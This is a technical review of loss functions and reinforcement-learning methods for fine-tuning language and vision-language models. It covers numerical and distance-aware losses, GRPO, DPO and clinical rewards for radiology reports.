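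Rege Cambrin, Gallipoli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy Optimization*, applied alternatives to cross-entropy, such as focal and Lovász loss, to language models that solved maths word problems and answered questions. These losses improved exact match by 36% on average over cross-entropy, without additional data. The best loss depended on the task, so a developer would have to try several.

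Focal loss and the plain-probability loss have both beaten cross-entropy on mathematics, which is surprising because they change it in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues suggest that models once learned too little from their training data and now tend to memorise it. The two results also come from different models and datasets, and nobody has shown that either loss would beat cross-entropy in the other's setting.

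### Vision-language models and rare findings

Few researchers have tested these losses on VLMs. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on visual reasoning problems and tested it on three sets of maths problems with pictures. DFT scored higher than cross-entropy on all three: 37.5% against 35.7% on MathVerse, 22.3% against 21.0% on MathVision, and 23.7% against 23.3% on WeMath. These gains are much smaller than those on text. Diagrams in maths problems are also probably more familiar to a pretrained model than retinal scans or chest X-rays.

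In specialised imaging, the model may give a low probability to the token that reports a rare finding. Suppose the reference for a chest X-ray correctly says "There is a small effusion", but after "There is" the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "a" only 0.05. Cross-entropy raises the logit of "a" with a gradient of 0.95. Under the plain-probability loss the gradient is 0.0475, a twentieth as much, and a cutoff at 0.2 removes the token from training. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that DFT may not suit hard examples or subjects that are rare in the training data.

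After DFT training on mathematics, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas. Neglecting these probably does little harm in a maths solution, but it could do more in the effusion example, where the neglected word is "a".

Some newer methods use more information than the probability of a single token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it is confident in one. To keep the model from losing general skills, it reduces the weight of reference tokens that contradict a confident prediction. In the effusion example, the model is confident in "no", so this method would also weaken the correction. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats an unlikely token differently depending on whether the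 model is confident about the tokens around it. On a text-only biomedical benchmark, its method scored 0.696, compared with 0.607 for the anchored version of DFT.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing a loss only after measuring the probabilities a model gives to reference answers. Template phrases would dominate the average probability over a radiology report, so a developer would learn more by measuring the probabilities of the words that state the findings, separately for common and rare diseases.

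## Can the loss take account of how far off an answer is?

As the bounding-box example showed, cross-entropy penalises a near miss as heavily as a distant one. Focal loss and the plain-probability loss do too. Suppose a scan shows a tumour of 12 mm, and a model that treats each number as one token gives "12" a probability of 0.6. It hardly matters if the other 0.4 goes to "13", but if it goes to "92", the model could give an answer that changes the treatment. All three losses would be the same in both cases. Several newer losses give near misses a smaller penalty.

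### Penalising numerical distance

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, proposed Number Token Loss (NTL), which adds a penalty wherever the reference has a number:

L = cross-entropy + λ · Σ_j p_j · |v_j − v|

Here p_j is the probability of number token j, v_j is that token's value, v is the correct value, and λ is 0.3 by default. The two tumour cases now have different losses.

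| Where the other 0.4 goes | Cross-entropy | Distance penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.51 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 92 | 0.51 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 | 10.11 |

Another version squares the difference between the correct value and the model's average prediction. It can miss large errors. For example, if the correct value is 4 and the model splits its probability equally between 0 and 8, the average is 4 and the penalty is zero.

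When experts disagree, the distance penalty on its own is lowest if the model puts all its probability on the median of their measurements. Adding the penalty to cross-entropy therefore pulls the model's probabilities away from how often the experts gave each measurement and towards the median, which is usually a sensible choice for a report that must state one size.

Zausinger and colleagues tested NTL on text-only models. On a large set of maths questions, it raised the accuracy of a 220-million-parameter model from 64% to 75%, and from 37% to 43% on questions harder than those in training. Computing the loss took only about 1% longer. *HouseholdBench* (2026) also found that NTL improved fine-tuned models' predictions of numbers and probabilities about household finances.

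The penalty of 32 in the table shows how one distant number can outweigh everything else in the loss. Zausinger and colleagues warn that this can destabilise training and recommend splitting numbers into single digits. Later results in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with the warning. NTL helped two text models that split numbers into digits, on both school maths problems and arithmetic. It hurt two models that use single tokens for numbers up to 999. One of these, Llama 3 8B, fell from 55.7% to 48.1% on the school problems. The models also differ in other ways, so how they split numbers may not be the only cause.

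### A target that fades with distance

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, supplement cross-entropy's all-or-nothing target with a second one that decays with distance from the correct token y:

q_v = exp(−d(v, y)/τ) / Σ_u exp(−d(u, y)/τ)

For digits, d is the squared difference and τ is 1. If the correct digit is 2, the target gives 0.56 to 2, 0.21 each to 1 and 3, and 0.01 each to 0 and 4. The full loss, DIST2Loss, is cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the KL divergence between this target and the model's probabilities. Because cross-entropy has the larger weight, the loss is lowest when the model gives 2 a probability of 0.96 and its neighbours about 0.02 each. *DEL* (2026) notes that NTL and DIST2Loss share a basic form in which each digit's distance from the correct one determines its penalty.

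In reinforcement learning terms, the target q is the best possible set of probabilities when the reward for a token is minus its distance from the correct one and the model also gets a bonus for keeping its probabilities spread out. Training can aim for q directly, without sampling answers and scoring them, as long as each token has its own score.

Chung and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Vision, a 4.2-billion-parameter VLM, to write the bounding-box coordinates of a described object. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the reference was at least 0.5. DIST2Loss raised accuracy on all eight test sets, by between 0.5 and 2.7 percentage points. A control that added cross-entropy on the number tokens without using distances changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points.

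The gains were larger with less data. When another VLM learned to control a robot arm from 1,000 examples, DIST2Loss raised its success rate from 49.6% to 53.9% on one set of tasks and from 46.2% to 51.5% on a harder set. With 100,000 examples, the gains were only 1.0 and 1.5 points, probably because the model can learn which values are close together from a large dataset. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) also supports plain cross-entropy for predicting numbers, although it did not study numbers embedded in longer text.

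These results come from one or a few runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The weight also matters. On a text task that involved scoring the quality of answers, DIST2Loss raised accuracy from 75.3% to 85.3% with the usual weight of 0.1. Doubling the weight reduced accuracy to 77.8%. Assigning the distances at random reduced it to 76.0%, which suggests that the model benefited from the distances themselves on this task.

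### Clocks and charts

Zuo and colleagues compared several losses on VLMs that read the time from pictures of clocks. Their own loss, SMMD, treats nearby numbers as similar when it compares the model's probabilities with the correct answer. The soft target in the table is a bell curve centred on the correct number. The figures are the percentages of clock times read exactly right.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Soft target | NTL | SMMD |
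|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.4 | 38.4 | 68.7 | 74.3 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 82.4 | 93.8 | 89.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.7 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 71.8 | 82.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 |

The same losses barely helped with questions about charts. Compared with cross-entropy, NTL changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +0.6 points, and SMMD raised it by at most 1.6. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is finding the right value in the chart. A loss that treats 40 as close to 41 does little to help a model that reads the wrong bar.

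It is also unclear how much the distances contributed to the improvement on clocks. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a simpler version of SMMD and got 68.6%, compared with 46.4% for cross-entropy. When they shuffled the values assigned to the digits, so that the distances no longer made sense, the model still reached 68.0%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the stronger training signal on digits. They did not test this by comparing against cross-entropy with extra weight on the digits.

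### Numbers made of several tokens

Splitting numbers into digits keeps the penalties small but distorts the distances. If the reference is 12 mm, an answer of 22 is off by 10 mm and an answer of 19 is off by 7 mm. But 22 changes a digit by one and 19 changes a digit by seven, so NTL penalises 19 seven times as heavily for the same probability, even though it is closer to the reference.

Teacher forcing can also hide how far off a wrong answer is. Suppose the reference is 40 and the model splits its probability between 40 and 39. The loss penalises the probability on "3" as the first digit exactly as it would if the model split its probability the same way between 40 and 30. Training never tests which digit the model would write after "3", because the model predicts the second digit with the correct "4" already in its input.

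Chung and colleagues suggest giving more weight to digits in higher places, from 1 for units to 4 for thousands, and adding a nearby number to the comparison, such as 39 when the reference is 40. In a small experiment on fitting lines, the average error was 0.092 with both additions, 0.098 without the place weights and 0.099 without the nearby number. The results varied by about 0.016 between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that either addition helps.

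A loss can also reconstruct the whole number from the digit probabilities. Zuo and colleagues tested such a loss, called NTIL, on the clocks. Two of the four VLMs were more accurate with NTIL than with NTL, and the other two were less accurate. On a text model, each training step took nearly three times as long with NTIL as with cross-entropy. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, which can score the whole number once the model has written it.

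### Disease grades

Soft targets suit grades with a clear order. With five grades from 0 to 4 and a correct grade of 2, the bell curve that Zuo and colleagues used would give 0.79 to grade 2 and 0.11 each to grades 1 and 3. Zausinger and colleagues object that this uncertainty is invented, because an obvious case gets the same target as a borderline one. If several doctors had graded each scan, the share who chose each grade would make a better target.

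Some lists of stages also have no single order. In Weers and colleagues' eye-scan categories, which start from a healthy eye, neither late wet nor late dry disease comes before the other.

The same idea works as a reward. In *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a VLM 1 point for the correct grade, 1/4 for a grade one step away, 1/16 for two steps and nothing for a larger error. When every sampled answer is wrong, an exact-match reward gives them all zero and the model has nothing to learn from, whereas the graded reward still favours the closer answers.

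They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning, using prompts that described what each grade looks like. The table shows the percentage of grades that were exactly correct.

| Training | Retinal disease | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.0 | 19.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no descriptions | 59.5 | 20.3 |
| With descriptions, exact-match reward | 43.5 | 24.2 |
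| With descriptions, graded reward | 60.3 | 30.1 |

With the same prompts, the graded reward did better than exact match on both datasets. On retinal disease, though, it barely beat reinforcement learning without the descriptions. A note in the paper suggests that the run without descriptions may also have used the graded reward. If that run used exact match instead, the graded reward mainly offset a drop in performance that came with the descriptions.

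Partial credit can also encourage a model to hedge. Suppose the chances of grades 0, 1 and 2 are 36%, 30% and 34%. Under exact match, the best choice is grade 0, the most likely answer. Under the graded reward, grade 0 scores 0.46 on average and grade 1 scores 0.30 + 0.36/4 + 0.34/4 = 0.475, so the model does best by choosing the least likely grade. The reward also treats underestimates and overestimates equally, although underestimating a disease may be much worse.

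### Species and other nested labels

A bird belongs to a species, a family and an order, so confusing two sparrow species is a smaller error than confusing a sparrow with a duck. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Li, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2025) adds two losses that use this structure. It tests them on CLIP, a model that matches images to labels instead of writing text.

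One of the losses smooths the target among related labels. It gives the correct species a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other species in the same family. If ε is 0.1 and the family has five other species, each of those gets 0.02.

The other, called a tree-path loss, pools the labels from all levels into one softmax. With three levels, its target gives 1/3 each to the correct order, family and species, and the loss is the KL divergence between this target and the model's probabilities. Contradictions between levels become rarer because the model is more often right at every level, not because the loss directly checks whether the predicted species belongs to the predicted family.

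The table shows the percentage of answers that were right at every level when Li and colleagues added the tree-path loss to cross-entropy at two different weights.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 50.2 | 64.9 | 72.0 |
| Aircraft | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.6 |
| Butterflies | 72.1 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.5 | 42.5 | 45.0 |

The result for aircraft at weight 2 may be partly luck, since weights of 0.5, 1 and 5 all gave about 44%. On chest X-rays, weight 2 also reduced contradictory predictions from 11.8% to 7.0%, but accuracy averaged over the levels fell from 65.8% to 64.9%. The model made about as many mistakes, but more of them fell on the same images. Using both losses gave 72.9% on birds, little more than using either one with cross-entropy.

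Applying this to a VLM that writes text would be harder, because names span several tokens. A loss computed on the first word would place "house sparrow" closer to "house finch", which belongs to a different family, than to "Spanish sparrow", a close relative.

### Captions that identify their image

For free text, a developer can measure distance with embeddings, vectors that a model computes so that similar images or texts have similar vectors. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, use them to train a captioner without any reference captions. Their method, SimLoss, averages the captioner's internal vectors for an image and converts the result to the format of a separate, frozen embedding model. The captioner then learns to make its vector for each image match the frozen model's vector for that image better than the other captioner vectors in the batch do:

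L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity between the frozen vector of image i and the captioner's vector for image j, N is the number of images, and τ is a temperature. In a batch of two images with a τ of 0.1, the loss is 0.13 if the similarity is 0.8 for the right match and 0.6 for the wrong one. The loss is 0.69 if the captioner's vectors are so generic that both similarities are 0.7. A second version uses reinforcement learning to reward finished captions for their similarity to the image.

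On 400 images with detailed human descriptions, SimLoss raised the share of supported statements in a 7-billion-parameter VLM's captions from 78.8% to 84.9%. The captions also shrank from 348 words to 115. The share of questions a model could answer from the caption alone stayed at 60%, which suggests that the shorter captions were as informative. But this share was between 59.5% and 60.2% for every method compared, so the questions may be too coarse to detect lost details. A language model judged which statements were supported, and Jain and colleagues warn that such judges often accept unsupported claims.

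SimLoss can teach only the distinctions that the frozen embedding model makes. Both versions described a driftwood moose as a deer.

### When distance misleads

Using distance in the loss makes most sense for measurements such as sizes and angles, provided that the formula fits the quantity. For angles, it must treat 359° as close to 1°, although the numbers are far apart. Zuo and colleagues also warn against using distance when numbers serve as codes. The vertebra T12 sits directly above L1, while T1 is far from both, so the difference between the numbers doesn't show how far apart two vertebrae are.

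A loss on box coordinates penalises a 10-pixel sideways shift equally for large and small boxes, although the shift reduces overlap much more for small ones. It leaves an IoU of 0.90 if the box is 200 pixels wide, but only 0.33 if the box is 20 pixels wide, in which case the box misses half of a small lesion.

Similarity in meaning is even harder to measure. "Fracture" and "no fracture" share most of their wording, and many embedding models place them close together, so a loss that penalises near misses less could give a reversed diagnosis only a small penalty. Training a model to identify the right image doesn't solve this either, because the model could tell one patient's X-ray from another's by the patient's build or a pacemaker, without detecting the fracture.

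A developer can set some distances by hand, since NTL accepts any table of distances between tokens. But the table compares single tokens, so it cannot capture the meaning of "no", which depends on the words that follow it.

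## How can a model be trained on a score for its whole answer?

A score for the finished report can reflect how the word "no" changes its meaning, which a loss on single tokens misses. To train on such a score, developers have the model write answers, which are then scored, and they adjust the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

### From a score to a gradient

Exact match, BLEU and RadGraph F1 all score finished text. Under greedy decoding, most small changes in the weights leave the text, and therefore the score, unchanged. When a word does change, the score can jump. Its derivative is therefore zero or undefined, so gradient descent can't use it to update the weights.

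The average score of sampled answers does change smoothly. If the model gives answer a the probability π(a), and the answer earns a reward of r(a), the expected reward is

J = Σ_a π(a) · r(a)

Suppose the model completes "The OCT scan shows" with either "no drusen", which earns a reward of 1, or "multiple drusen", which earns 0. If "no" has a probability of 0.40, the expected reward is 0.40. Raising the probability to 0.41 raises the expected reward to 0.41, although greedy decoding would still produce "multiple".

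For a real report, nobody can add up this sum. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are already 10^40 possible sequences of ten words. Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient from samples instead ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model's probabilities). The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so

∇J = Σ_a r(a) · ∇π(a) = Σ_a π(a) · r(a) · ∇log π(a) = E[ r(a) · ∇log π(a) ]

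The average E is over answers sampled from the model. A developer can therefore sample a few answers, compute the gradient of each one's log-probability as in SFT, and multiply it by the reward. This estimate is called REINFORCE. The scorer only has to return a number, so it can be a program, another model or a doctor.

If all rewards are positive, REINFORCE raises the probability of every answer it samples, including poor ones, and favours better answers only by raising theirs faster. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, b, from each reward. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) shows that this leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled answer. The probabilities π(a) of all possible answers always sum to 1, so the baseline contributes b · Σ_a ∇π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0.

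A baseline makes the estimates less noisy. In the drusen example, the update to the logit of "no" is 0.6 when the model samples "no" and zero when it samples "multiple", so the average update is 0.24. With a baseline of 0.4, the two updates are 0.36 and 0.16. The average is still 0.24, but the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.10, and the model now also learns when it samples the wrong answer.

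The average of 0.24 is also the gradient of the plain-probability loss for a token with a probability of 0.4. The two methods give the same average gradient when only one answer earns the reward, but not when a correct paraphrase can also earn it.

### SFT as a special case

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes several training methods with one formula, which multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability in an answer by a coefficient. In SFT, the answers come from experts and the coefficient is always 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT in terms of rewards, with the reference as the only answer, a reward that is always 1 and a baseline of zero.

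Wu and colleagues derived a different implied reward, 1/π(y), only because they rewrote SFT as if the model had sampled the answers itself. Both descriptions give the same gradient. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) uses the original description and classes SFT as off-policy, meaning that the training answers come from a source other than the current model.

SFT therefore never tests what the model would write. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does, which puts it partway between SFT and reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with cross-entropy. The coefficient is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer counts however it is worded. In a test on maths problems with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeekMath* found that sampling fresh answers from the current model worked better than sampling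 them all before training, especially late in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the paper introduced, also makes wrong answers less likely, and it worked better still.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* keeps the reference answers but uses the model's current chance of success as a baseline. If the model already answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the reference answer gets a weight of 0.1, so questions the model often gets wrong count for more. Unlike the baseline in REINFORCE, this one changes the average update, because the answers don't come from the model.

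### Early results with captions and boxes

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduces MIXER, a method that starts with cross-entropy training and then moves to REINFORCE. REINFORCE did not work from random weights, because random text almost never gets a useful reward. MIXER first applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence, then gradually extends it back to the first word. During this stage, the model continues from words it generated itself, which reduces exposure bias.

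A headline-writing model trained using MIXER, with ROUGE-2 as the reward, scored 16.2 on ROUGE-2, compared with 13.0 for cross-entropy training. Its BLEU score was lower, at 5.8 compared with 8.2, so the improvement did not carry over to a closely related measure.

Rennie and colleagues used the score of the model's greedy caption, the one it would normally write, as the baseline. Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than that baseline. On a standard set of everyday photographs, this method raised CIDEr, a measure of overlap with several human captions, from 90.9 to 106.3.

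Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, applied the same idea to a model that outputs bounding boxes as tokens. They sampled two sets of boxes for each image and used the score of one as the baseline for the other. The reward was the number of objects found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Average recall rose from 54.4% to 68.4%. In a related experiment, mean average precision rose from 39.2% to 54.3%, but the model also learned confidence scores from a separate supervised loss.

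### GRPO step by step

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO saves the memory and computation that network needs, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it usually needs more samples per prompt, because each answer's value depends entirely on the others in its group.

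Training starts by sampling a group of answers for an image and prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Gundersen and colleagues used eight per chest X-ray. A scorer then gives each answer a reward, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four reports on one scan earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is 0.218.

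| Report | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 | Strong push down |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 | Weak push down |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 | Weak push down |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.61 | Strong push up |

The advantages always sum to zero, so a reward of 0.4 lowers a report's probability here but would raise it in a group with a lower mean reward. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.425, 0.445, 0.445 and 0.485 would give the same advantages, even though such small differences might be noise in the metric.

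The model then updates its weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each answer and over the group:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), which trained medical VLMs with GRPO, set ε to 0.2. If "no" had a probability of 0.40 in report 4, the reward stops pushing it up at 0.48. For a token in report 1 that also started at 0.40, the reward stops pushing it down at 0.32. When the model samples new answers, their token probabilities set new limits.

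Clipping matters when developers make several updates with the same answers. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so ρ was always 1 and clipping had no effect. Gundersen and colleagues used different clipping limits for increases and decreases.

The last term penalises the model for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the result of SFT. It adds β · (π_0/π − 1) to a token's advantage, where π_0 is the token's probability under the starting model and π is its current probability. With a β of 0.04, as in both *DeepSeekMath* and *Breaking Failure Cascades*, a token whose probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.8 gets a correction of only −0.02. If the probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.01 and the model samples the token anyway, the correction is +1.56, almost as large as the advantage of report 4. The penalty therefore does little to stop the model from becoming more confident,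 but it strongly discourages the model from abandoning words that were likely under the starting model.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all four reports earn the same reward, whether 0, 0.4 or 1, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the gradient from the rewards is then exactly zero, which leaves only the penalty for drifting.

With a right-or-wrong reward, all the answers in a group often get the same score. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups. If it has only a 1% chance of reporting a rare finding, it misses the finding in all eight reports 92% of the time. GRPO then provides no training signal about the finding, while cross-entropy would strongly raise the probability of the unlikely word in the reference report.

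In a GRPO run on maths problems with eight answers per group, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found equal rewards in 59% of training steps. The share grew from 54% early in training to 62% late. *VL-Rethinker* (2025) reports a similar trend for a 72-billion-parameter VLM, with the share of examples with useful advantages falling from about 40% to below 20%.

A reward that gives partial credit produces fewer ties. Developers can also reduce ties by choosing examples where the model's answers vary. Lu and colleagues sample ten reports for each chest X-ray and favour images whose reports differ most in diagnosis. This method needs no reference reports, but it passes over images where the model is consistently wrong.

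### One advantage for the whole answer

All the tokens in an answer share its advantage. If report 4 correctly says "no drusen" but also mentions fluid that isn't there, GRPO raises the probability of both statements. Other reports with the same false statement will tend to score lower, so the error averages out over many samples, but this makes learning slower.

Sharing one advantage across all the words in a report is useful because it can keep GRPO from training on an opening that every report has, whereas cross-entropy trains on it every time. Suppose all four reports have the same length and begin with "The OCT scan shows". The gradient for these words is the same in every report, except that it is multiplied by that report's advantage. The advantages sum to zero, so the gradients for the opening cancel exactly.

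After the reports diverge, the cancellation is no longer exact. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that this particularly affects VLMs, because correctness depends mostly on what the model sees, while the text of its reasoning contributes more to the gradient. Lu and colleagues address a similar imbalance by multiplying the advantage by a larger weight for diagnostic words. *DeepSeekMath* instead scored each step of a solution, which worked better than one score per answer but requires a scorer that can judge unfinished solutions.

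### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no scorer and no sampling during training. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting. If a model maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, its best probabilities are proportional to π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

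r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_0(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO can therefore train the model directly to give the better answer, y_w, a higher implied reward than the worse one, y_l:

L = −log σ( β · log(π(y_w)/π_0(y_w)) − β · log(π(y_l)/π_0(y_l)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Before training, π equals π_0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With a β of 0.1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.63. The gradient is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

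If the better answer is "The OCT scan shows no drusen" and the worse one is "The OCT scan shows multiple drusen", the log-probabilities of the first four words are the same in both and cancel. The loss then depends only on "no", "multiple" and the words that follow them. DPO can therefore concentrate training on the decisive words without a list of them, provided that the answers differ in little else.

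The loss can also fall while the better answer becomes less likely. If the better answer's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the worse answer's drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the loss decreases to 0.64, but the model writes neither answer 70% of the time. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counters this with an extra term that penalises the model if the better answer becomes less likely than it was under the starting model.

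### Building pairs for images

One way to build pairs is to sample two answers from the model and compare them with a trusted source. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) scored each answer by how many of the objects, attributes and spatial relations in human captions it mentioned, and dropped pairs with similar scores. These pairs contain the model's own mistakes.

Developers can also insert an error into a correct answer, which lets them control the type of mistake. However, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) warns that models trained on such pairs often learn to recognise the editing. The warning is about reward models, which learn to score answers, but a model trained with DPO could presumably learn the same shortcut. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) instead edits the image or the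 question and has a VLM answer the altered version, which produces an answer that reads naturally but is wrong for the original image and question.

Even well-made pairs don't guarantee that a VLM uses the image. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, a test of invented content, the version trained without images did about as well or slightly better. If the worse answers tend to be less plausible or differently worded, the model can learn which answer to prefer from the text alone. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) reports that the probability of the preferred answers grew faster during DPO when the model had no image than when it had one.

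Wang and colleagues' remedy is a second type of pair, which has the same answer but two different images:

L = −log σ( β · log(π(y|m_w)/π_0(y|m_w)) − β · log(π(y|m_l)/π_0(y|m_l)) )

Here m_w is the original image and m_l is a random crop of it. The text is the same for both, so the preference can only come from the image. The table shows results for the full method, mDPO, which combines this loss with DPO and the extra term. The MMHalBench score runs from 0 to 6.

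| Model and training | MMHalBench score | Answers with invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before | 2.11 | 58% |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 57% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% |

Part of Bunny's improvement may come from including fewer objects in its answers. On another benchmark, the share of a picture's objects that appeared in its answers fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. LLaVA's share rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, so leaving out objects doesn't explain its improvement, which was smaller than Bunny's.

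Random crops may leave the important part of the image visible. *AdaViP* (2025) therefore removes key objects from the image and fills in the background. *PEA-DPO* (2026) found that a similar approach, removing the key evidence, worked better than masking random blocks, rotating, cropping or blacking out the image.

Removing evidence is less suitable for negative findings, because erasing part of a healthy retina doesn't make "no drusen" false. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids this by pairing two similar images that have different correct answers. For eye scans, a developer could pair a healthy eye with one that has drusen. Each scan's report would be the better answer for that scan and the worse answer for the other, so a model that ignored the images could not rank the two reports correctly for both scans.

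### Cost, signal and data

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained text models with all three methods. The last row of the table gives its estimates for three passes through the data on H100 GPUs.

| | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Experts | A fixed set of pairs | The current model |
| Signal | One target per token | One comparison per pair | One score per answer, and none if the group ties |
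| What developers supply | Reference answers | Pairs of better and worse answers | Prompts and a scorer |
| GPU-hours | 11 | 33 | 160–320 |

GRPO takes more GPU time than SFT or DPO mainly because the model has to write its answers one token at a time, while SFT and DPO process a finished answer in a single pass. Gundersen and colleagues used about 154,000 prompts per run, for which they had to generate and score 1.2 million answers. They ran 32 copies of the reward software so that scoring would not hold up training. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, one pass of GRPO took 110 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

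DPO can take only slightly longer than SFT. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM with the same settings for both and reported 2.6 hours for DPO and 2.5 for SFT on eight GPUs, although DPO needed about twice as many arithmetic operations. These times don't include making the pairs. The pairs also stay fixed, so as training proceeds, they may no longer contain the model's current mistakes.

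The comparison with rejection-sampling fine-tuning is closer. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) used each method to train a text model on three sets of maths problems. On a separate set of 500 school maths problems, GRPO scored 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points higher, or seven to nine problems. On the easy training set, GRPO took 15.5 GPU-hours and rejection sampling took 21.3. On the mixed-difficulty set, GRPO took 27.1 and rejection sampling took 7.0, but the totals were almost equal, at 32.0 and 31.0, when evaluation and the search for good settings were included.

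SFT provides a denser signal than GRPO, but most of it concerns wording, while GRPO's single score can be based on the diagnosis. GRPO still requires expert work in radiology, because the usual clinical metrics compare each generated report with one written by a radiologist. If a developer has only correct answers and no way to score new ones, Wu and colleagues consider SFT the only viable option.

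Many developers use these methods in sequence. SFT comes first because a model has to produce some good answers before training can reward them over bad ones. *InternVL3.5* (2025) then adds preference training on fixed data, followed by online reinforcement learning with a method similar to GRPO. The two stages together improved the VLMs more than online reinforcement learning alone and took half the GPU-hours.

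## What have clinical rewards achieved in radiology reports?

Chest X-ray reporting has the most evidence on rewards for correctness among specialised VLM tasks. Models trained on such rewards usually score higher on clinical metrics than they did after SFT alone. But researchers often measure the gain with the same metrics they used as rewards, and only a few have asked clinicians to judge the reports.

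### Early rewards for matching findings

In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first rewarded the model for using the same medical terms as the reference report. Software extracts the terms from both reports, and the reward is the F1 score of their overlap. A false statement can earn this reward. If the reference rules out a left pleural effusion and the model writes that the effusion has grown, "pleural" and "effusion" still match.

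Their second reward therefore adds a language model that detects contradictions. A matching term no longer counts if its sentence contradicts the most similar sentence in the other report. The detector correctly classified 77.8% of test pairs from radiology reports, so the reward still contained errors.

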